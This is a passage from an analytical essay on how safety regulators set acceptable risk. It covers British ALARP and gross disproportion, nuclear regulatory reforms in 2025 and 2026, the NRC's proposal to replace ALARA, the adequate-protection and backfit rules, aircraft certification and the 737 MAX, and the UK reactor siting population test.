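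ONR also has discretion in enforcement. It first decides whether the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, without considering government policy or the effects on other sites. It then decides what to do about any shortfall, when it may consider both. If stopping work at one site would increase the danger at another, ONR can permit the work even though the operator has not met its legal duty. Keeping the two decisions separate at least leaves a record that the operator fell short.

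*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses these targets. The duty to reduce risk has never ended at the lower boundary, though it is easy to assume that it does.

### Did European law require an absolute duty?

In 1989 the European Community adopted a directive on workplace safety. Article 5(1) makes employers responsible for their workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work" and does not mention practicability. The European Commission concluded that Britain's practicability qualification was unlawful. It complained formally in 1997 and sued in 2005.

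In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission pointed out that the directive's preamble says safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It also noted that the British and Irish delegations had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause during the negotiations and failed to get it. The directive let states excuse employers for unforeseeable or exceptional events, but the Commission said this was nothing like a test of reasonableness.

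Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a guarantee against all risk. It also argued that its system was strict in practice, because every employer was automatically liable to prosecution unless it could prove a narrow defence, and because criminal penalties deter employers more than damages paid by an insurer.

The Commission's position weakened as the case went on. It accepted that employers did not have to provide a zero-risk workplace, and even that they could decide some risks were too small to need any precaution. It still argued that the employer should be responsible if an accident happened anyway. Such a rule assigns responsibility for harm but leaves the employer free to run the risk. The Delaney Clause is absolute in a different sense, because it stops a company from selling the product.

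The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It found nothing in Article 5(1) that required liability without fault, and held that the Commission had not explained how the British clause reduced the employer's duty. It did not declare that "reasonably practicable" met the directive's standard. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity", and McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, thought the matter might not end there. For the Commission it has ended, because Britain has left the European Union.

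### An "unjustified gloss"

The second challenge came from a British judge in a case about noise. Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire from 1971 to 2001 and lost some of her hearing. Until 1989 the noise averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over a working day. A 1972 official code of practice recommended a limit of 90. She sued under the Factories Act 1961, which required every workplace to be "made and kept safe" so far as was reasonably practicable.

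The Court of Appeal found for her. It held that a workplace is either safe or not, whatever people at the time thought acceptable. According to Old Square Chambers, a group of barristers, the court treated Asquith's words in *Edwards* as the classic statement of what was reasonably practicable. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). According to its press summary, the majority thought "safe" must be judged by the knowledge and standards of the time, and that an average employer could rely on the official code until the late 1980s. The dissenters thought employers should have known by 1976 that quieter noise could damage hearing, and could have provided ear protection at modest cost.

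In the leading judgment, Lord Mance called the requirement of gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The statute requires only that the employer do all that is reasonably practicable.

Some lawyers treat this as settled law. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) presents the remark as what "the Court said". His firm, Burges Salmon, made a submission on this point to the 2025 nuclear review, and he welcomes the review's proposal to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. HSE and ONR have not treated the remark as binding. Both still tell their inspectors to use gross disproportion, ONR in guidance it revised thirteen years after the judgment.

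The regulators are probably right. In English law only the reasoning a court needs for its decision binds later courts, and the employers in *Baker* won because of the code of practice and the meaning of "safe". The press summary doesn't mention the remark. The 2025 review recommends legislation to change the test, which would hardly be necessary if the Supreme Court had already changed it. Still, Lord Saville agreed with Lord Mance's judgment, Asquith never said that gross disproportion was the only excuse, and a future court could easily adopt the remark.

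That would matter a lot to the neighbours of the chemical plant. The company would still have to prove its case and follow good practice. But if it needed to show only that a cost of £1.0 million was out of proportion to a benefit of £136,000, it would very likely succeed, and the neighbours' risk would stay at 9 in 100,000.

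## Why "as low as" standards keep tightening, and attempts to stop them

An operator who follows ALARP adds precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Officials in Britain and the United States now think that in the nuclear industry this stopping point keeps moving closer to zero risk. Fingleton, the economist who led a government taskforce on British nuclear regulation in 2025, describes a "ratcheting up of standards". In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made much the same complaint about "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American rule for radiation doses.

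The law intends some tightening. If a filter that cost £10 million ten years ago now costs £1 million, an operator that could refuse to fit it then may have to fit it now. Critics object to standards that tighten when neither the risk nor the cost of reducing it has changed.

### From one plant to the next

The process starts with relevant good practice, the established standards that an operator must normally meet before anyone compares costs with benefits. Fingleton's taskforce found that the latest plant design and its safety case (the operator's written argument that the plant is safe) can drive what counts as good practice. Suppose the designers of one reactor add a spare cooling pump because their site has an unreliable water supply. Inspectors approve of the pump and come to see it as part of a well-protected plant. The designers of the next reactor have a reliable supply, but they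 must fit a spare pump or explain why they haven't.

Regulators assume that whoever developed a good practice already weighed its cost against the risk. That is reasonable for a guard on a metal press that thousands of workshops use. But when a country builds very few reactors, good practice may be only what one firm agreed to do on one site.

The second firm can argue that the pump is unnecessary. According to the taskforce, firms often add the measure instead because they expect that to take much less effort than persuading the regulator. Some newcomers to the British industry also worry that pushing back will damage their reputation with inspectors. Firms short of experienced staff treat the regulator's guidance to its own inspectors as a list of requirements, and some people in the industry mistakenly call it "regulatory good practice". Inspectors can make this worse by telling a firm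 that a design is not good enough without saying what would be, because they regard working that out as the firm's job.

Hardly anyone gains by reversing this tightening. An inspector who lets a firm leave out a safeguard may be blamed for an accident but will get no credit for the money saved. Many operators have little reason to seek the savings, because they face little competition and consumers and taxpayers end up paying their costs. Removing an existing precaution is even harder to justify, because the operator must ask to run the plant at a higher risk than it does now.

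The taskforce's clearest example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for the British regulators' review of new designs. The reactor's pool for used fuel is on the operating deck, as is standard for this type. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifts at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. An inspector suggested dual lifting systems, ramps or major changes to the building. One of the ramps would have required a 230-metre structure and a redesign of the whole site. The taskforce says some alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after Hitachi-GE had spent considerable extra time and money.

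This case shows the burden of resisting tighter standards, since the original design survived. The designers gave way on the same reactor's ventilation system, adding high-efficiency filters to two exhaust systems during the review. The change was expensive and, according to the taskforce, cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, then on the linear no-threshold model the filters lowered a neighbour's chance of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure.

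Firms can win when they argue for proportionate controls. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did so over earthquake protection for a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. This required no change in the law, so much of the tightening in Britain must come from how firms and inspectors behave.

### The 0.02 millisievert objective

Inspectors stop pressing for improvements once a plant meets the lower objective in ONR's numerical targets. For radiation reaching people outside a site in normal operation, the objective combines two figures. The Tolerability of Risk framework treats a yearly death risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and the linear model puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert. Dividing one by the other gives the dose:

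0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, or 135 times the objective. Almost all of it comes from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight delivers four times the objective. In Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, people receive 8.3 millisieverts a year, so moving there from an average part of the country adds 280 times the objective to a person's yearly dose.

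These comparisons make the objective look far too cautious, which is the taskforce's view, but they don't settle the matter because the framework concerns risks that one party imposes on another. Under the same linear model, the average yearly dose carries a risk of about 1.35 in 10,000, which is above the framework's ceiling for the public. Nobody concludes from this that background radiation is intolerable, and the figure can't show how much extra radiation a power station may impose either.

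The taskforce also points out that Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for public doses of no more than 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts. That comparison is a little unfair to ONR. Those figures are planning ceilings, and operators must still reduce doses below them where reasonable, whereas ONR's objective is the level at which inspectors stop pressing for further reductions.

The best evidence that standards tighten as performance improves is from 2006, when the regulator revised its safety principles and lowered its dose targets to match a fall in the industry's average doses. ONR acknowledges that the reductions in the targets were "not prompted by reviews of risk estimates", which had barely changed.

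Defenders of the system are right that, in law, the objectives bind nobody and only guide inspectors on when to stop pursuing a matter. The taskforce replies that firms and inspectors treat them as real targets, because ONR's own principles describe them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". Outsiders can't easily check this claim about behaviour. The taskforce did not reference the consultation responses behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. It also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, and its discussion of the dose targets includes no estimate of what they cost. The 2006 change is harder to dispute because the regulator described it.

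### What the taskforce proposed and what the government accepted

The taskforce wanted ministers to define what "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" mean for the nuclear sector, because it saw this as a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. Ministers would then formally direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

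The legal duty now continues below that level, but under the proposed direction the regulators would normally accept that an operator who reached it had done enough. This would be a de minimis exception like the one American courts refused to read into the Delaney Clause, except that elected ministers would create it openly.

The taskforce's other main proposal was to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. New regulations would list the factors to consider, including the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. The last factor would be a bigger change than it sounds, because ALARP does not explicitly take account of an activity's wider benefits to society.

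The Chancellor had accepted all 47 recommendations in principle before the full response came in March 2026. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) departs from the taskforce on both proposals.

| Issue | Taskforce, November 2025 | Government, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining tolerable risk | Ministers define it | An independent expert panel defines the terms, and regulators implement its advice "as appropriate" |
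| Broadly acceptable risks | A formal direction deems them ALARP | A statement clarifies what regulators expect |
| Gross disproportion | Replace it with proportionality | Keep it and define it in legislation |

The last row matters most for operators, because a definition could tighten or loosen the test. If it set the disproportion factor near the upper level at three instead of about ten, an operator there could refuse a measure costing five times its benefit, which it must install now. The government promises that any change will maintain the protection of workers and the public, which seems to rule out a definition that loose. Some clarity would help, since the government's own description reverses the test. It says that operators must act provided that "the benefit in risk reduction" is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, when they must act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate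 to the benefit.

The government calls the 0.02 millisievert target "overly conservative", but it has told the expert panel not to revise the linear model, the legal dose limits or the framework itself. As long as the panel keeps both the risk estimate of 5 per cent per sievert and the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million, the target will work out at 0.02 millisieverts. The panel could decide that for nuclear sites "broadly acceptable" means 1 in 100,000, which would give 0.2 millisieverts, within the Canadian and Japanese range. Or it could keep the number and tell ONR to stop using it as a target.

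The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. The regulator could then take the benefits of nuclear power into account directly, whatever happens to the definition of gross disproportion.

### Where the British reforms stand

The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The think tank also found that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. A different body, which oversees the reforms as a whole and reports directly to the Prime Minister's office, did start work in July. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) describes its first meeting,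 under Lord Vallance.

Meanwhile, ONR's consultation on its revised safety principles closed on 18 September, and it expects to publish the final version in December, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). ONR therefore appears to have drafted the principles before receiving the definitions they were meant to reflect. A separate ONR policy, published on 30 September, describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and lists sources from outside the nuclear industry that inspectors may consider. This addresses one of the taskforce's complaints, but it may not change the behaviour of firms that over-comply to avoid arguments.

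The government planned to consult on the definition of gross disproportion by summer 2026 and to finalise the change by the end of the year. Until the law changes, operators must meet the existing test.

### How ALARA tightened in the United States

American radiation law limits the dose that workers and the public may receive. It also requires power stations, hospitals and universities to make reasonable efforts to keep doses below those limits, a standard known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). The idea goes back to 1959, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable". Later versions put more stress on reasonableness.

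The dose limit and ALARA have had different histories. When the international commission cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to 20, averaged over five years, the NRC kept 50 in its 1991 rule. In 2012 its staff recommended laying the groundwork for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. Changing the limit takes a formal decision, which people can oppose, but ALARA could become stricter without one.

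The NRC helps judge which reductions are reasonable by publishing, in NUREG-1530, a dollar value for each person-rem of radiation avoided. A person-rem is one rem (10 millisieverts) to one person. Such a value can be worked out from the risk. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, one rem carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer, so if avoiding a death is worth, say, $10 million, avoiding one person-rem is worth $5,000.

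Suppose ten workers will each receive 0.1 rem during a repair, or 1 person-rem in total, and a $20,000 shield would halve it. At $5,000 per person-rem, the reduction is worth $2,500, so a plant using that value could leave the shield out. But the NRC says that American licensees generally use benchmarks well above its own figure, and that these vary widely. A plant willing to spend $50,000 per person-rem would value the same reduction at $25,000 and buy the shield.

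In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions asking it to abandon the linear model and drop ALARA. It explained that the rule requires reasonable measures, not an absolute minimum dose. The agency still describes the rule that way, but in 2026 it said that in practice the test of reasonableness had "gradually become an expectation" that licensees would use any available means of reducing a dose. It attributed this to over-cautious use of the linear model at very low doses, combined with the threat of enforcement. Licensees may be penalized for spending too little on shielding, but not for spending too much.

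This agrees closely with the British account, but the two are not fully independent evidence of how the industry behaves. In 2021 the NRC heard complaints about the cost of ALARA but kept the rule. It changed its position after the President ordered it to reconsider.

### Executive Order 14300 and the proposed rule

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". The American Institute of Physics notes in its policy news service that the order criticised the current model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

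The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it two weeks later. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says it would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The agency accepts that the linear model has limitations at very low doses, but kept it because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready to use in regulation. It also declined to adopt a "go/no-go" system, in which a licensee would only have to show that doses were below a limit. Such a system would need evidence of a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. According to a 2020 analysis that the agency cites, that threshold, if it exists, is no higher than 1 rem, whereas the yearly limit for workers is 5 rem.

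The agency proposes to delete the term ALARA from all its regulations and guidance, because it decided that clarifying the term would not bring a lasting change. A "graded approach to dose management" would replace ALARA. Basic duties such as training, monitoring and warning signs would always apply, and stricter measures would start as doses passed set levels below the limit. Guidance would suggest those levels.

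The purpose of the lower layer would change too. Suppose the guidance set the first level at 1 rem a year, and a cheap shield could cut a worker's dose from 0.6 rem to 0.3. Under ALARA, the plant ought to use the shield because it is a reasonable way to reduce the dose. Under the graded approach, the extra measures exist to keep doses under 5 rem, so the plant could go without the shield.

The proposal would also let licensees apply for higher public dose limits in particular cases, and let some workers exceed an annual limit if their total dose over several years stayed within a limit. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would raise dose limits for radioactive discharges as well. The NRC (2026) emphasised in its announcement that it would keep the existing limits for workers and the public.

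### Too far, or hardly anywhere?

Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now. McDermott (2026) asked in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* whether doses could rise gradually towards the limits once ALARA had gone. The NRC told her that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects. That is hard to reconcile with the linear model it has just decided to keep, in which every dose carries some risk. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, a worker who received the full annual limit of 5 rem would have about a 1 in 400 additional lifetime chance of fatal cancer.

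Others think little will change. The news article *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard* calls the proposal evolutionary and cites the agency's estimate that it would save industry about $9.5 million a year across power, medicine and research. Licensees could keep their existing radiation programmes unchanged, since these would already comply. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't expect major changes at today's large reactors either.

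The small saving is odd if ALARA has been as expensive as the NRC suggests. Perhaps the excess was never very large, or much of it lies in effects that the agency could not put in dollars. Or licensees may keep spending more than the rule requires, as they did when NUREG-1530 gave them a reason to stop. If so, the larger effect will come from new reactors, whose designers can plan around the limits from the start and have no older programme to keep.

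The NRC took comments on its proposed radiation rule until 31 August, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). McDermott reported in July that the agency expected to finalise the rule in the coming months, and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The rule still appears to be a proposal, although the NRC has since completed another rule under the same executive order. That rule covers contested licensing hearings, and the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) dates it to 3 November 2026.

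If the NRC is right, a rule that required balancing became, over several decades, close to a demand for every available reduction. The Delaney Clause drifted the other way, as officials found ways to take dose into account for impurities, packaging and animal drugs. Both drifts probably happened because people avoid the decision they would find hardest to defend, which under an absolute ban was often removing a product that officials thought harmless, and under a balancing test is signing a document that says a known risk is small enough to leave alone.

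## What a pass-fail licence does, and where the line moves

ALARP and ALARA apply to a plant for as long as it runs, but it first needs a licence, which the regulator either grants or refuses. Under most safety law, a company may act until an official shows that it shouldn't. OSHA, for example, had to show a significant risk before it could tighten the benzene limit. Under a licensing law, the applicant has to supply the evidence, and if the regulator still has doubts, the reactor may not start or the aircraft may not fly.

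A pass-fail licence works only if the regulator is willing to refuse an applicant who has already spent the money to build. Trade unions worried that it would not be willing to refuse a reactor near Detroit, whose owner had a construction permit before anyone had found that the plant would be safe to operate. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld the permit. It said that the company was building "at its own risk", that all its funds might "go for naught", and that the regulator still had to make a full safety finding before the plant could run.

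Regulators sometimes refuse a licence, but the applicant usually does more work and tries again. In January 1984 a licensing board turned down the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the contractors' work. After reinspections and further hearings, the board approved the plant that October.

### Adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license a reactor unless it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act doesn't define this standard or set a number for it. The NRC defines it through its rules on design, equipment and staffing, and sometimes calls it "no undue risk".

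The question of whether cost can affect what counts as adequate protection came to court over "backfits", changes that the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island thought the NRC's 1970 backfit rule had let old plants go without improvements, while a later NRC task force said that indiscriminate backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that required a backfit to bring a substantial safety gain that justified its cost. The rule exempted backfits needed for adequate protection from the cost test, but the NRC explained that the test would apply to any decision to raise the level of protection that counted as adequate.

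The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when it ordered a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but struck down the 1985 rule. Judge Mikva found two tiers in the Act. In the lower tier, the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". In the upper tier, it may order further precautions, and since it need not order any, it may use whatever cost-benefit test it likes. The court struck down the rule because it let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

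Mikva admitted the word "adequate" might leave room for other considerations, but he relied on the statute's silence about cost, as the Supreme Court later did for air quality limits in *Whitman*, and on the regulator's own past practice. In a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee plant, the NRC's predecessor had refused to weigh the need for electricity against the danger, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The court also said adequate protection would almost certainly fall short of "zero risk". Judge Williams, who wrote the opinion on Orange No. 17 later that year, agreed that cost could count in the upper tier but would not join the discussion of the lower one, because the parties did not dispute it.

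The ruling is hard to enforce. When a standard sets no numerical limit, a commission that finds a precaution too expensive can conclude that protection is adequate without it and never mention money. A court would then struggle to show that cost was the reason.

### What the backfit rule lets through

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records that the same court upheld the new version in July 1989. *Backfitting*, in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, shows the text in force in July 2026. The NRC may order a change only if it substantially increases protection and its cost is justified. This test does not apply when a plant is breaking existing rules or its own written commitments, when the change is necessary for adequate protection, or when the NRC is "defining or redefining" what counts as adequate. If a change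 is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC "shall always require" it, though cost can still influence the choice between methods that reach the required level.

The NRC's choice of tier can therefore settle the outcome. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the agency ordered American reactors to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel if a plant lost all power. It treated this as a matter of adequate protection, so nobody had to show that the equipment was worth the money. The staff also wanted filters on the emergency vents of about thirty older reactors, similar in design to those that failed at Fukushima, but classed them as an extra improvement. On the figures alone the filters cost more than they were worth, although the staff argued that benefits they could not price made up the difference. The commissioners put off a decision in 2013 and dropped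 the idea in 2015.

### The safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy that set numerical goals for reactor safety. For a person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

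If accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer kills about 2 in 1,000, the goals come to 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The first is below the 1 in a million that British regulators call broadly acceptable, and the second is above it.

A plant does not lose its licence for missing a goal. According to an NRC policy paper, the statement "was not a regulation" and mainly shaped the guidelines for backfit analysis. The goals therefore help the NRC decide which improvements are worth paying for in the upper tier, but the lower tier has no such figure. That omission is reasonable, because an estimate of accident risk adds up thousands of uncertain failure rates, and a licence that depended on the total would give the applicant's engineers a strong motive to find a lower one. The drawback is that outsiders have no published level of risk against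 which to check a finding of adequate protection.

### What recent laws changed

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, kept the words "adequate protection" but required the NRC to change its mission statement. According to an NRC staff paper, the new statement had to specify that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear technology. The version on the NRC's *about advance act* page describes the agency as protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of that technology. In *"ADVANCE Act" Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety* (2024), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that Congress was about to erase 50 years of independent safety oversight.

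That overstates what a mission statement can do, because the 1987 ruling interprets a section that Congress did not change. But the new mission does affect how the NRC writes its rules. In a July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC cites the Act and says it considered the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. If the NRC ever used those benefits to help define adequate protection, it would contradict the Maine Yankee decision that the court endorsed.

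The other large change is Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026. Older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so designers of other types had to ask for exemptions from requirements that did not suit their designs. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, Part 53 drops the standard list of design criteria and has applicants analyse the hazards of their own design.

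It keeps one firm number. In the worst accidents that the safety systems must be able to handle, a person at the edge of the site must receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in two hours. On the linear model, that dose adds about 1 in 80 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, so engineers use it as a design benchmark and do not consider it an acceptable dose. For other accidents, the section *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires risk measures that are "acceptable to" the NRC and "an appropriate level of safety". Those words give the regulator at least as much discretion as "adequate protection" does. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from a group that promotes advanced reactors, called for agreement on the measures but accepted that they could not establish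 adequate protection alone.

Part 53 also lets an applicant justify a site in a more populated area after considering "societal risks and benefits". The older siting rule already allowed something similar. It preferred thinly populated areas but let the NRC consider economic factors when judging a site that was neither remote nor close to a large city.

### One in a billion

American rules for large aircraft require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, said in a 1988 advisory circular that this means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

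European guidance explains where the figure came from. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with systems failures responsible for about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, which allows one such accident per 10 million hours from all its systems together. The regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

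1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Manufacturers cannot test whether a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, so they have to calculate it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours, and would need to fly for about 1,000 years without a single failure to give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was met. Engineers instead list the ways each system can fail and sort them by their effect. A "catastrophic" failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in 10 million, and a "major" one less than once in 100,000. The engineers then work backwards from each failure to the parts that could cause it, and combine those parts' failure rates, known from tests and service records.

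Redundancy makes the very small numbers possible. Suppose a control channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If an aircraft has two channels and either can fly it, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which passes easily. This assumes that the two failures are independent. If 1 per cent of failures come from a cause that disables both channels, such as shared wiring or a fire, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10 million, and the design misses the target a hundredfold. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for common causes. For software they don't calculate a rate at all. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that nobody could measure software reliability at this level in any practical amount of testing. Regulators require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure could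 be catastrophic, and trust the result.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed this test in March 2017. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. Under the rules, a single faulty sensor can be enough to cause a major failure, and the permitted probability is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within a few seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing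 had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. The FAA had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times while other alarms sounded, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 much the same happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. Fewer than 400 aircraft of this type were in service, and the oldest had been flying for under two years.

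Nobody applied the one-in-a-billion rule to MCAS, because Boeing had put the failure in the wrong class based on a guess about how pilots would react. The rule did not prevent that mistake, and a stricter one would not have either.

In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If the fleet grew to 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, that would be one crash in 30 million hours, more than 30 times the rate the certification rule allows for a single failure. No manufacturer could have gained approval for a new aircraft with that rate. But the MAX already had its certificate, and the FAA let it keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The United States grounded it on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so.

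The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, and a single event can trigger it only once. In 2024 the FAA also wrote into its rules that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, a principle that had long appeared in its guidance. That principle would have ruled out the original MCAS design only if Boeing had classed the failure correctly.

### A ratio below one

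Some licensing tests leave much less room for judgement. Britain uses a formula from the 1960s, the semi-urban density population criterion, to decide whether a reactor site has too many people nearby. *Too Close To Home* (2026), a critique by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, sets out the method. The Office for Nuclear Regulation counts the people in rings one kilometre wide, out to 30 kilometres from the reactor, and divides the circle into twelve 30-degree sectors. It gives each ring a weight based on how much radioactive iodine an unprotected person there would absorb after a hypothetical accident, so the weight falls with distance.

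The weighted population is then compared with a benchmark. If P is the number of people in a ring, A its area, w its weight and D the benchmark density, the site's score is

F = sum of (w × P) ÷ sum of (w × D × A).

D is 5,000 people per square kilometre for each sector and 1,000 for the full circle. The full-circle ratio must be below one at every distance, so empty land 25 kilometres away cannot make up for crowding within the first five kilometres. Every sector must also pass.

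As an example, take invented weights of 10, 3 and 1.5 and a sector three kilometres long. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the three parts of the sector would hold about 1,309, 3,927 and 6,545 people. The weighted benchmark would be about 34,700.

| Who lives in the sector | Weighted population | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing estate of 4,000, within 1 km | 40,000 | 1.15 | Fail |
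| Town of 20,000, between 2 and 3 km | 30,000 | 0.86 | Pass |

The formula is compensatory within a sector, where empty land can offset a town, but not between sectors. A site with open sea in eleven sectors still fails if the twelfth contains the estate.

The government's planning policy for nuclear power, EN-7, came into force on 18 December 2025 and kept the population test as a pass-or-fail criterion. The policy no longer limits developers to the eight sites in its 2011 predecessor, and the minister weighs most of the other factors. Fingleton's taskforce told Parliament in 2026 that the population test is based on outdated technology and bad science.

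The best objection is that the formula ignores differences between reactors. Stephenson Harwood compares a 1.6-gigawatt station with a small reactor that has a twentieth of the output. The smaller one contains far less fuel, and therefore far less iodine, yet the estate in the example scores 1.15 whichever reactor it is near. The formula also leaves out the prevailing wind and modern safety systems that work without power or an operator. The firm suggests revising the numbers, replacing them with a judgement, or dropping the test and using the accident assessment that operators must already prepare under 2019 emergency regulations.

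An adjustment for the amount of fuel would be easy to defend, since anyone can check how much a reactor holds. Credit for safety systems would be harder to defend. The formula assumes a release and is based on who would be exposed, so it still protects people if the designer's safety claims are wrong. An assessment that began with the accidents the operator thinks likely would lose that independence, and the MAX shows how an approval can rest on one such assumption. The critics are right that the present rule may exclude some harmless sites, but even Stephenson Harwood concedes that it gives developers certainty.

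### Exemptions

American licensees can ask the NRC to excuse them from a requirement if the plant will still be safe. Frequent requests may mean that the requirement is a poor fit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, the NRC's Mike Franovich calls regulating by exemption "inherently inefficient". The July 2026 proposal, one of several under Executive Order 14300, would let applicants depart from the general design criteria without an exemption and propose their own risk-based acceptance criteria. The NRC expects the whole package to save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Comments closed on 31 August, and the agency expected a final rule in December, according to the industry forum post *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026).

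An exemption leaves the rule in place and creates a record of the departure and the reason for it. The proposal would give up that advantage. If applicants can choose their own criterion, a plant that meets a different one still complies, and an outsider who wants to know how often the NRC has accepted an alternative has to read each application.

### Davis-Besse

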